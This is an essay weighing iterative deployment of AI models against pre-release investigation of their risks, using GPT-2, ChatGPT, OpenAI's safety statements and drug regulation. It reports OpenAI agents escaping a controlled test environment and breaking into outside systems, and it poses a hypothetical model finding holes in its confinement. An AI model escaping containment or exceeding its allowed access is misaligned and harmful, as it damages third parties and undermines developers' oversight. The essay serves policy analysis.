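# Learning by deployment versus investigating AI risks before release

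## How AI models are tested and released, and how the dispute began

A company that has trained a new AI model can look for its dangers before or after releasing it. Release, also called deployment, means making a model available for real use by people outside the developer. Investigation before release covers all the work of finding and measuring risks before that point, including testing, outside review and written risk analysis. Developers investigate both before and after release, and the dispute is over how much of this work may wait until the public has the model.

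One side holds that a model's risks become apparent only in real use. On this view, releasing a series of increasingly capable models, and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safer, is itself a safety method, called iterative deployment. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which has written that deployment improved its understanding of safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

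Critics of learning by deployment argue that anyone who exposes people to a danger must investigate it first, and that learning from release makes the public bear the risks of the developer's research. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

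### The route of a model to the public

Developers start by training a model. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. For chat models, people then rank the model's answers, and the developer trains it further towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI (2022) described this step when it launched ChatGPT. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they have to look for them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that GPT-2 could do basic translation to and from French, although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English and French made up 0.025% of it.

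Developers first look for risks through evaluations, which are sets of tasks or questions that measure what a model can do or how it behaves, and through red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. The results can delay a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests models during development and before deployment for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then withhold it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

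The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures. Although OpenAI is the leading advocate of learning by deployment, it does not propose to learn about mass-casualty weapons that way. It concedes in a footnote that while past deployments are a good source of information about existing risks, a wholly new risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

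After the first tests, the developer's own staff may start using the model for real work, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring that covers the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access.

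Selected outsiders, such as research partners or customers, usually get access next. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, pause or withdraw. General release then opens the model to anyone who signs up. The model usually still runs on the developer's servers, and people reach it through a web page or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to it.

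The last stage, which many developers never reach, is publishing the weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The distinction that matters for this dispute is between a hosted model and a downloadable one. A developer that hosts its model can watch for risky behaviour, limit the rate of requests and revoke a user's access. Once the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can run a copy and remove its content filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

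A developer does not always choose when that happens. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### The control dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated it in its standard form in 1980. As *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) restates it, people can easily change a technology in its early phases, but they do not yet know what its social effects will be. By the time they know the effects, society has built so much around the technology that it is hard to change.

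In 1900, for example, a government could easily have restricted or redesigned the motor car, but nobody could have warned it about smog or commuter suburbs. By 1970 the effects were obvious, and by then whole cities had grown up on the assumption that people would drive.

People have tried to escape Collingridge's dilemma in two ways. Some try to anticipate a technology's consequences while its design is still open. Van de Poel thinks this is laudable but limited, because surprises remain and because people tend to drift towards thrilling, unlikely scenarios. His example is the "grey goo" of self-replicating nanorobots that eat the planet, which he thinks drew attention away from more important ethical issues in nanotechnology. Others try to keep change possible for longer by introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. This tradition includes Karl Popper's "piecemeal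 social engineering", the political scientist Charles Lindblom's account of muddling through, and Collingridge's own later argument for trial and error, small decisions and flexibility.

Investigation before release is an example of the first way out of the dilemma, and iterative deployment is an example of the second. Iterative deployment resolves the dilemma only if the people who learn something from it can still act on it. That may be possible with a hosted model, but not once a model's weights are published, at least for that model, because the period when it is easy to change ends on the day of publication.

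Van de Poel takes a middle position. He argues that a new technology amounts to a social experiment, whatever its makers call it, because unforeseen effects are likely even after all reasonable efforts to foresee them. In his view, society can still choose whether to run the experiment deliberately, under ethical rules and in a way that lets people learn from it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In AI, the dispute began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model. That model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any prompt. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version and a technical paper. It called the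 decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Many researchers were annoyed because the field was used to sharing its models. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some thought OpenAI was withholding the model only to attract media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also reported a split between those who saw the decision as "a smart precaution" and those who saw it as "a publicity stunt".

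Over the next nine months OpenAI released the rest, one size at a time.

| 2019 | Size released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias; partners get the two larger models |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on release and social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models |
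| November | 1.5 billion | Code, weights and a detector for GPT-2's text; updated report |

In August OpenAI reported that, in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation operation would. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it could only delay its spread. In November the company added that readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down, which made it more willing to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which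 was not enough to rely on by itself. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Only some of these findings came from release. People studying the largest model before the public had access produced the credibility scores, the propaganda tests and the detection rate, so that work was investigation before release in the ordinary sense. The public stages showed what people used the smaller models for, such as code completion and grammar correction, and that abusers seemed uninterested.

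That last finding came from watching public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues saw some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and no sign of anyone building anything. They noted that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals would not have shown up there. Nine months of monitoring could not establish whether GPT-2 was harmless, the delay had helped, or the people worth worrying about were out of view.

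### ChatGPT and the quarrel over what GPT-2 meant

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" meant to gather feedback and show the system's strengths and weaknesses. The launch post called it the latest step in the company's "iterative deployment" of AI systems, which was by then OpenAI's established name for its method. OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or followed harmful instructions. It hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Unlike in 2019, anyone could try the new system on the first day, and it stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could alter it or switch it off.

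In March 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted its earlier caution with GPT-2. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. In the discontinuous view, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, so a developer can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. In the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, AGI is reached through a series of systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

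Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked closely on the GPT-2 release, objected that the company was rewriting its history. As Nolan reports, Brundage wrote that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it: "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step." He said that none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He was more worried that the new account seemed intended to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger can stop a release.

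Brundage has a stake in how people remember the episode, but he seems to be mostly right about the history. The 2019 announcement gives disinformation and spam as reasons and does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. Solaiman and colleagues explain the staging as a way to use findings from smaller models in deciding about larger ones, which is close to a definition of iterative deployment. The company's account has some support, because in 2019 OpenAI also presented the decision as an early case of safety concerns that it expected to grow, and hoped it would serve as a case study. OpenAI was therefore partly preparing for stronger models, but it could do that without believing that they would arrive all at once.

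The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) offers a third reading of the episode in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He accepts iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but objects to judging the GPT-2 release by hindsight. In early 2019 nobody knew what a freely available GPT-2 would do. Although the answer turned out to be "nothing", he argues that the point of going step by step was to test that while OpenAI could still turn the model off. The argument is a good one, but it overstates OpenAI's control over the actual release. Each step made the model's weights downloadable, so OpenAI could hold back the next size but could do nothing about the sizes already out. Mowshowitz's distinction between open and closed iterative deployment covers this, since he thinks a developer that keeps its model closed can responsibly move much faster because it has better options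 if something goes wrong.

### Three questions inside the dispute

The dispute involves at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others, though people on both sides tend to argue as if there were only one.

What people can learn only from use is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the risk. Researchers could measure how convincing GPT-2 was without releasing it, but they could not measure whether spammers would choose to use it. Some problems that appear in real use can be found before public release. The failures of the long-running model in 2026 were discovered while access was still internal, so evidence that tests miss things does not by itself show that the public has to find them.

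People who agree that only release would have shown how people use ChatGPT can still disagree about whether that knowledge was worth the harm. That judgment has to consider more than the faults users report. According to thezvi, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off interest in AI and spending on it, an effect that has little to do with what OpenAI learned from the release. It also matters whether the lessons apply to the next model. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description.

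Chaudhry accuses OpenAI of experimenting on the public and asks what entitles the company to do so. OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety does not answer him, because it concerns what the company learns. Even if OpenAI learned a great deal and the benefits outweighed the harms, that would not settle whether it was entitled to expose people to risk to get the knowledge. In 2019 OpenAI negotiated terms with the universities that studied its unreleased models. Nobody negotiated with the people most likely to suffer if the fears about GPT-2 had proved right, who were those who would read the fake articles and open the phishing emails.

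## The case for learning by deployment

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment in a series of statements since 2023, though none of them sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, they give five premises and a conclusion:

1. How much harm a model does depends on how people use it.
2. No set of tests can foresee all of those uses.
3. The failures of today's models teach developers how to make tomorrow's safer.
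4. Today's failures are small enough to repair.
5. Society needs time with each new level of capability to adapt to it.
6. Gradual release is therefore safer than working in secret and then releasing one very powerful model.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls iterative deployment one of the most important things the company has figured out. He thinks the worry about publishing GPT-2's weights was misplaced, but that it led OpenAI to this strategy. His account of this history is closer to Brundage's than to the one the company gave in 2025.

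The list contains two arguments, one about what the developer learns from its users and one about what everyone else learns from living with AI. A developer that learned nothing from its users could still argue that release had given schools, employers and legislators time to get used to the technology. The difference matters because laboratory tests can replace some of the developer's learning but very little of society's.

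### The argument before AI

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made much of this case in the 1940s against planners who wanted to rebuild whole societies from a blueprint. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he defended reforming one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. If a reform of that size goes wrong, it does limited damage and the reformers can adjust it. Popper also argued that governments learn more from small reforms. A government that changes everything at once cannot tell which of its measures caused which result, so it learns little even from a disaster.

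Charles Lindblom came to a similar view by asking how officials make policy. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that they cannot list every goal and every consequence before they choose. Instead, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and revise it later. Lindblom thought this was usually wise. Earlier steps show officials what similar steps are likely to do, so they never have to predict the result of a large change. Each step also tests the predictions behind the previous one, and if a step turns out badly, officials can often correct it quickly. These advantages depend on the next step resembling the last, which Lindblom's officials could usually count on because they were adjusting familiar policies.

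Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a theory of safety. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to recover from them. He attacked a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they have shown it is harmless.

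Wildavsky argues that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever materialise, and cannot tell in advance which ones are real. If they try to prevent them all, they spend most of their money and attention on things that would never have happened, and have less left for whatever does happen, including dangers nobody imagined. A town that spends its whole emergency budget on walls against one predicted flood has no money left to fight a fire. Forbidding risky trials deprives people of the experience from which they learn to cope with unexpected dangers. It can also leave them less safe, because a new technology may remove more danger than it creates, as vaccines do.

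Wildavsky still saw a place for anticipation. He thought it made sense when people know what is coming and how to stop it, while resilience suits dangers they know little about. By that standard, a developer should test before release whether a model helps with known biological weapons, and may deal with many of the surprises after release. The standard is harder to apply to a danger that people understand poorly and that might be too large to recover from, because Wildavsky's advice for poorly understood dangers is to rely on recovery.

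Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this tradition to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when laboratories invent them quickly. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved developers because they think such limits would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They prefer to build resilience through stronger defences for software and public health, reporting of AI incidents, and technical expertise inside government.

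Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports OpenAI's conclusion less than it might seem to. It attributes safety mainly to slow adoption and the work of regulators and defenders, and only in small part to what developers learn from their users. If they are right about slow adoption, early failures should occur mostly in tasks where little is at stake, because hospitals and power companies will wait. But fraudsters don't face the purchasing reviews that slow institutions down, so against deliberate misuse the argument depends on defences being built in time.

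### Uses that nobody foresees

OpenAI spent more than six months working on the safety of GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it to the public. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explained that such work could not be enough because the company can't predict all the good ways people will use its technology, "nor all the ways people will abuse it". OpenAI therefore offers its best models through its own services to a gradually widening group of people, so that it can watch for misuse and build defences based on what people actually do rather than on theories about what they might do.

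Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, since the text may be the same in both cases. The danger depends on who sends the email and to whom, so even a thorough test will miss it if it looks only at the model's output.

The example also shows that release can teach the developer only if the developer can see the harm. OpenAI sees the request for the email but not the inbox where it arrives, so it may know no more about the fraud after release than before. The same problem arose with GPT-2, when the people watching public forums could not see the groups that worried them most. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly put the main defences elsewhere, for instance in email filters, but then the operators of those filters do much of the learning.

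In 2026 OpenAI extended the claim from unpredictable people to unpredictable models. "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", OpenAI wrote, after its staff ran into new failures in a model built for long tasks. This is reasonable for systems that act on their own for hours or days, but it changes the argument. Only outside users can show what they will do with a model, but a developer can learn how the model itself behaves over long tasks mainly by giving it such tasks.

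### From today's failures to tomorrow's models

In a straightforward example of learning by deployment, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect as a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. The company reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content than its previous model, GPT-3.5. This self-reported figure doesn't separate the effect of the flagged answers from that of GPT-4 being a stronger model. Wrong answers are also an easy kind of failure to learn from, because users can notice them and have a reason to complain. Users won't report scams they wrote with the model, or false answers they didn't recognize as false.

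The larger claim is that lessons from deployment carry over to future models. OpenAI was more careful about this in a 2025 statement than in its slogan that deployment aids safety. It called insights from earlier models or other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future models, and warned against assuming that current training will produce well-behaved models by default.

One objection, from thezvi, is that progress has already come in jumps. He counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases where something new became possible. He expects the important jumps to come later, and fears one at which existing safety methods stop working just as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability contributes to both. He adds that a developer facing exponential growth will act too late if it refuses to act "too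 early" on the effects it can already observe.

OpenAI's premise requires the kinds of failure to stay similar enough for old remedies to work. It doesn't strictly require smooth progress in capability, and it can fail even while capability rises steadily. Suppose each new model is slightly better than the last at finding holes in the software that confines it. For several generations no model finds one, and the developer learns, correctly, that the confinement works. Then a model does find one, even though capability rose no faster than before.

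### How small is small enough?

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) explains why a developer would want to learn from failures while they are still repairable. The company wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. If a developer keeps everything private until it has a system powerful enough to transform the world, it will first see how its technology works in real use when mistakes can do the most harm. Releasing weaker versions lets it make mistakes earlier, when, in OpenAI's words, "the stakes are relatively low".

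By October 2026 Altman was arguing more broadly that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. According to Dnews' Greek account of the same interview, *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Altman would refuse a bargain that guaranteed no large cyberattacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with the technology. He would not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI.

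That differs from the 2023 premise that failures can be repaired. A failure outweighed by benefits to other people may remain just as bad for the person it harmed. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam does not get them back because a stranger wrote better software. Altman may be right about the balance of good and harm, but to show it he would need to account for the total and how it is distributed among people, which he cannot do with evidence that developers learn from mistakes.

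He returned to the subject in November, after OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into several organisations' systems, including government systems and those of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he described the incidents as lessons and said that the only known way to make the technology safe was to face reality. But the Hugging Face break-in is an odd example of iterative deployment. Dnews reports that the agents had escaped from a controlled test environment, so the break-in was a failure of testing that hurt an outsider before any release. It shows that investigation before release can itself endanger the public, which critics of OpenAI's method also have reason to worry about. It provides little evidence about whether releasing a model to the public makes the next one safer.

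OpenAI has always acknowledged that the case for learning by deployment might stop holding. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of good and bad in deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It listed malicious users, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers as possible causes, but did not say how much of any of these would be too much. In its 2025 statement, the company said it might then restrict a model to trusted users or constrained settings, or release tools made by the AI instead of the AI itself. thezvi thinks learning by deployment works well only if developers also use it to learn when to stop.

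In the autumn of 2026 the company moved some way towards an answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and frontier models are the most capable ones.) Developers would then have to provide written evidence during training, before release. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote about limiting how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Both positions are compatible with learning by deployment for weaker models, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that facing reality is the only way to learn.

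### Time to adapt

Testing is least able to replace deployment in helping society adapt. In 2023 OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adjust the economy and pass regulation. Altman repeated in 2026 that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, and that it can't do this "in a vacuum". As examples of adaptation, he said that defenders should use the new models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and that governments should prepare countermeasures that work against any pathogen, since a model might help someone create a new one. He also wrote that OpenAI does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy, because it still has to make the systems themselves safe.

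Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* sets out the gradualist view that people prepare better for both technical and political problems when change comes slowly and they have concrete AIs to think about. For example, a school can't write a sensible rule about AI-written essays by reading a technical report.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to build superintelligence as its first product, away from commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he now attached more importance to deploying AI incrementally and in advance. His main reason was that even people who work on AI struggle to imagine a very powerful system, so somebody has to show it to them. He expected that once they saw it, rival companies would become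 more cautious and governments would want to act.

This was more a shift of emphasis than a reversal. He still saw merit in staying out of the market's daily competition, and he said that even a company working in private would release its superintelligence gradually in the end. He also gave a practical reason for the change, that development might take a long time. His view carries some weight because he was arguing against the plan on which he had founded his company. But he only predicted how people would react and gave no evidence that they do react that way.

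Society needs time as well as exposure to adapt to AI. If a new model arrives before schools, courts and security teams have dealt with the last one, they face a series of surprises even under gradual release. OpenAI seems to accept this. In *Built for broad benefit*, it wants the world to be able to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that society's defences and safety research can keep pace. In the same statement, it expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, which would probably shorten the gap between models.

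Release may also reduce the time society has to adapt, which it is supposed to provide. thezvi points out that ChatGPT brought OpenAI a great deal of capital and attention, that rivals can learn from released models, and that a habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready influences other companies' decisions. The comparison between gradual release and one sudden release usually assumes that very powerful AI arrives on the same date either way. If each release brings that date closer, society gains more experience with AI but has less time to apply it. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. In 2023, OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible drawbacks of deployment.

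### Does it matter that the argument is profitable?

A company that sells access to models has an obvious reason to believe that selling access makes the world safer. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted in passing that OpenAI's 2025 position "aligns well with their commercial strategy". A year later, the outlet's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* made a similar point about Altman's principles.

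The argument can be sound even though AI companies benefit from it, just as a drug can work even though its maker profits from it. Popper, Lindblom and Wildavsky had no AI models to sell, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who are academics, reach some of the same conclusions.

OpenAI's financial interest does matter for how far outsiders should trust its judgment on the points the argument leaves open. The developer of a hosted model holds most of the records of use, decides what counts as a small failure, and decides when the balance has shifted, whereas drug regulators see the trial results. In 2023 OpenAI could answer this concern by pointing to a cap on its shareholders' returns, meant to reduce its incentive to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous, and to the nonprofit that could override its for-profit interests. The nonprofit still has a role, but the company gave up the cap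 in its restructuring of October 2025. By November 2026, as 凤凰网 reports, it was planning to sell shares to the public, and Brockman's stake was worth at least $30 billion. Altman holds no shares. On the same day, Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported him warning that the industry's race for more powerful models needed greater caution. He may well mean it, but his sincerity is a poor substitute for the cap that OpenAI had offered as a check on its own incentives.

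### Could developers have learned it another way?

A developer may learn something from release that it could have learned another way. To show that release was necessary, the developer would have to compare what happened with what a longer investigation would have found, and consider what that investigation would have required. OpenAI's statements include examples of what it learned from release but hardly any attempt at this comparison.

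The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, raises this kind of objection. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI says OpenAI implies that the only meaningful evidence about alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) is the kind that companies like OpenAI can gather. MIRI concludes that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that.

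MIRI's description is somewhat unfair to the 2025 statement. In that statement, OpenAI says it assesses models before and after deployment and looks for chances to study dangerous behaviour in secure environments, even where it can't observe that behaviour in the real world. The description fits Altman's remark of November 2026 much better. The case of the long-running model also supports MIRI's description. OpenAI said this case "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although only its own staff had used the model.

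The objection is stronger against some parts of the case than others. Developers could learn a good deal about how a model behaves from internal use, outside testers and longer trials. They are much less likely to learn before release what millions of people will choose to do with it, or how a profession will reorganise around it, because those people have not yet made their choices. OpenAI's argument holds up well for this second kind of knowledge, provided that the harm stays small and somebody can see it.

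However, the conclusion compares gradual release with only one alternative, secrecy followed by a single large release, which few of OpenAI's critics propose. Before opening a model to everyone, a developer can publish its findings, let outsiders examine the model, give a few hundred users access, and wait. OpenAI's premises make a good case against keeping everything secret until release, but they don't settle how much a developer should learn about a model before any member of the public uses it.

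## The case for investigating before release

A developer that trains a model creates whatever risks come with it. It is also best placed to study them, because it has the model, the training records and the money, while the people who will live with the risks have none of these. If the developer could have discovered a danger at modest cost and did not try, it cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know. It should therefore have to produce evidence about the risks before it exposes anyone, rather than leave the public to prove the danger afterwards.

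The argument is much older than AI. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The owner has doubts about the ship that an overhaul would settle, but overhauls are expensive. He reminds himself how often it has come home safely and sincerely convinces himself that it will do so again, but it sinks. Clifford held that the owner had no right to be confident on the evidence he had, and would have had none even if the ship had arrived safely.

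Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes slowing AI down. Yet ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes his advice to any company that isn't confident in a product's safety: "don't release it". Clifford's shipowner would have passed that test, because he sincerely believed his ship was safe even though he hadn't investigated. The main disagreement is over what a developer has to do to earn its confidence.

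A developer that is able to study a risk can't necessarily be trusted to do it thoroughly, because a launch date gives it reasons to stop looking early. It also lacks some of the relevant knowledge. A bank's fraud team knows more about scams than an AI company does, and a virologist knows more about pathogens. The developer's position therefore gives it a duty to pay for the investigation and give such experts access to the model, but not to do all the work itself.

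How much a developer should spend on investigating a risk before release depends on the harm the investigation might prevent. Suppose a danger exists with probability *p*, a study would reveal it in time with probability *q*, and the harm avoided would be *H*. The study costs *c*, and delaying the benefits of release costs the public *d*. On a plain cost-benefit view, the developer should do the study if *pqH* is greater than *c + d*. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would do $2 billion of damage, and a 50% chance that the study would find it in time, the study is worth doing as long as *c + d* is less than $10 million. A developer left to itself will probably investigate less than this, because it pays all of *c* while other people bear most of *H*.

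The duty to investigate also has a limit. If no study could reveal a danger, *q* is close to zero and waiting achieves nothing. OpenAI says roughly this about what millions of people will choose to do with a model. Someone who favours investigating first can agree and still insist on looking for every danger a study could find.

### What counts as enough

Nobody can test for everything, and Wildavsky's criticism of "trial without error" applies to anyone who demands that developers do so. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US appeals court ruled against asbestos manufacturers and held that a manufacturer's research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". That standard suggests four requirements for AI developers. They should use all reasonable means to identify risks, and do more as the possible harm grows. They should also test for every kind of failure that people have already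 seen in similar systems, let outsiders check the results, and decide in advance which results would stop the release.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Ordinary risk management starts from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its capabilities also depend on how users prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

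A developer has to decide what level of risk is acceptable before measuring it, because a team that has spent a year on a model will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. In the risk-management standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify or measure any risks. Leading AI developers have written rules of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three companies' policies and finds that they include conditions for halting both development and deployment.

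A company can still override or rewrite its own rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership may reject the recommendation, with a board committee overseeing the decision. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of risk, including warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the detailed warning signs were missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels work.

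The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after concluding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Outsiders can place little reliance on a rule that its author can change after seeing the results, even when the revision is an improvement. This revision came with new compulsory monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the most capable training runs.

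Pressure to meet launch dates can also compromise the investigation. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. If the report is right, sufficient investigation before release requires running the tests safely as well as running enough of them.

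### Drugs: permission before sale

People who want AI companies to investigate risks before release usually take drug regulation as their model. For example, a 2026 opinion piece in Observer argues that AI laboratories should keep developing at full speed but thoroughly evaluate the safety of each new model before broad release, as drug companies do with new medicines.

Much of the modern system of drug regulation was a response to thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies.

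Americans mostly escaped the harm thalidomide caused because of Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 1938 law required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety, but let them start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept objecting and asking for better data, first about nerve damage in adults and then about pregnancy, and the American manufacturer never satisfied her. But the law put so few conditions on trials that the company could carry out something close to a release and call it research. It gave more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors for "investigational" use. Some 20,000 Americans took them, often without knowing that the drug was experimental. About 17 children in the United States were born with defects caused by thalidomide, though some of their mothers had got the drug abroad.

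In 1962, Congress began requiring manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait until the FDA actively approved it before selling it. They also had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people and, with some exceptions, get the patients' consent.

Today a company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. In phase 1 it gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to check safety and dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually between 300 and 3,000. If the FDA approves the drug, the company and the agency keep watching for side effects, because trials of this size miss rare ones. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people contains no case is about 74% (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). Merck's painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in 1999. Millions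 of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Drug regulators also learn from use. Drug regulation differs from a company's iterative deployment in what is required before wide use begins and in who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

A better testing rule in 1957 might not have caught thalidomide's danger. Standard tests on rats largely missed it, and researchers reproduced the malformations in rabbits only in 1962, once they knew what to look for. But the British distributor advertised the drug as completely safe for pregnant women when nobody had done the studies to support that claim. A company that doesn't know whether a product is safe for some group can at least stop recommending it to them.

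### What did the delay cost?

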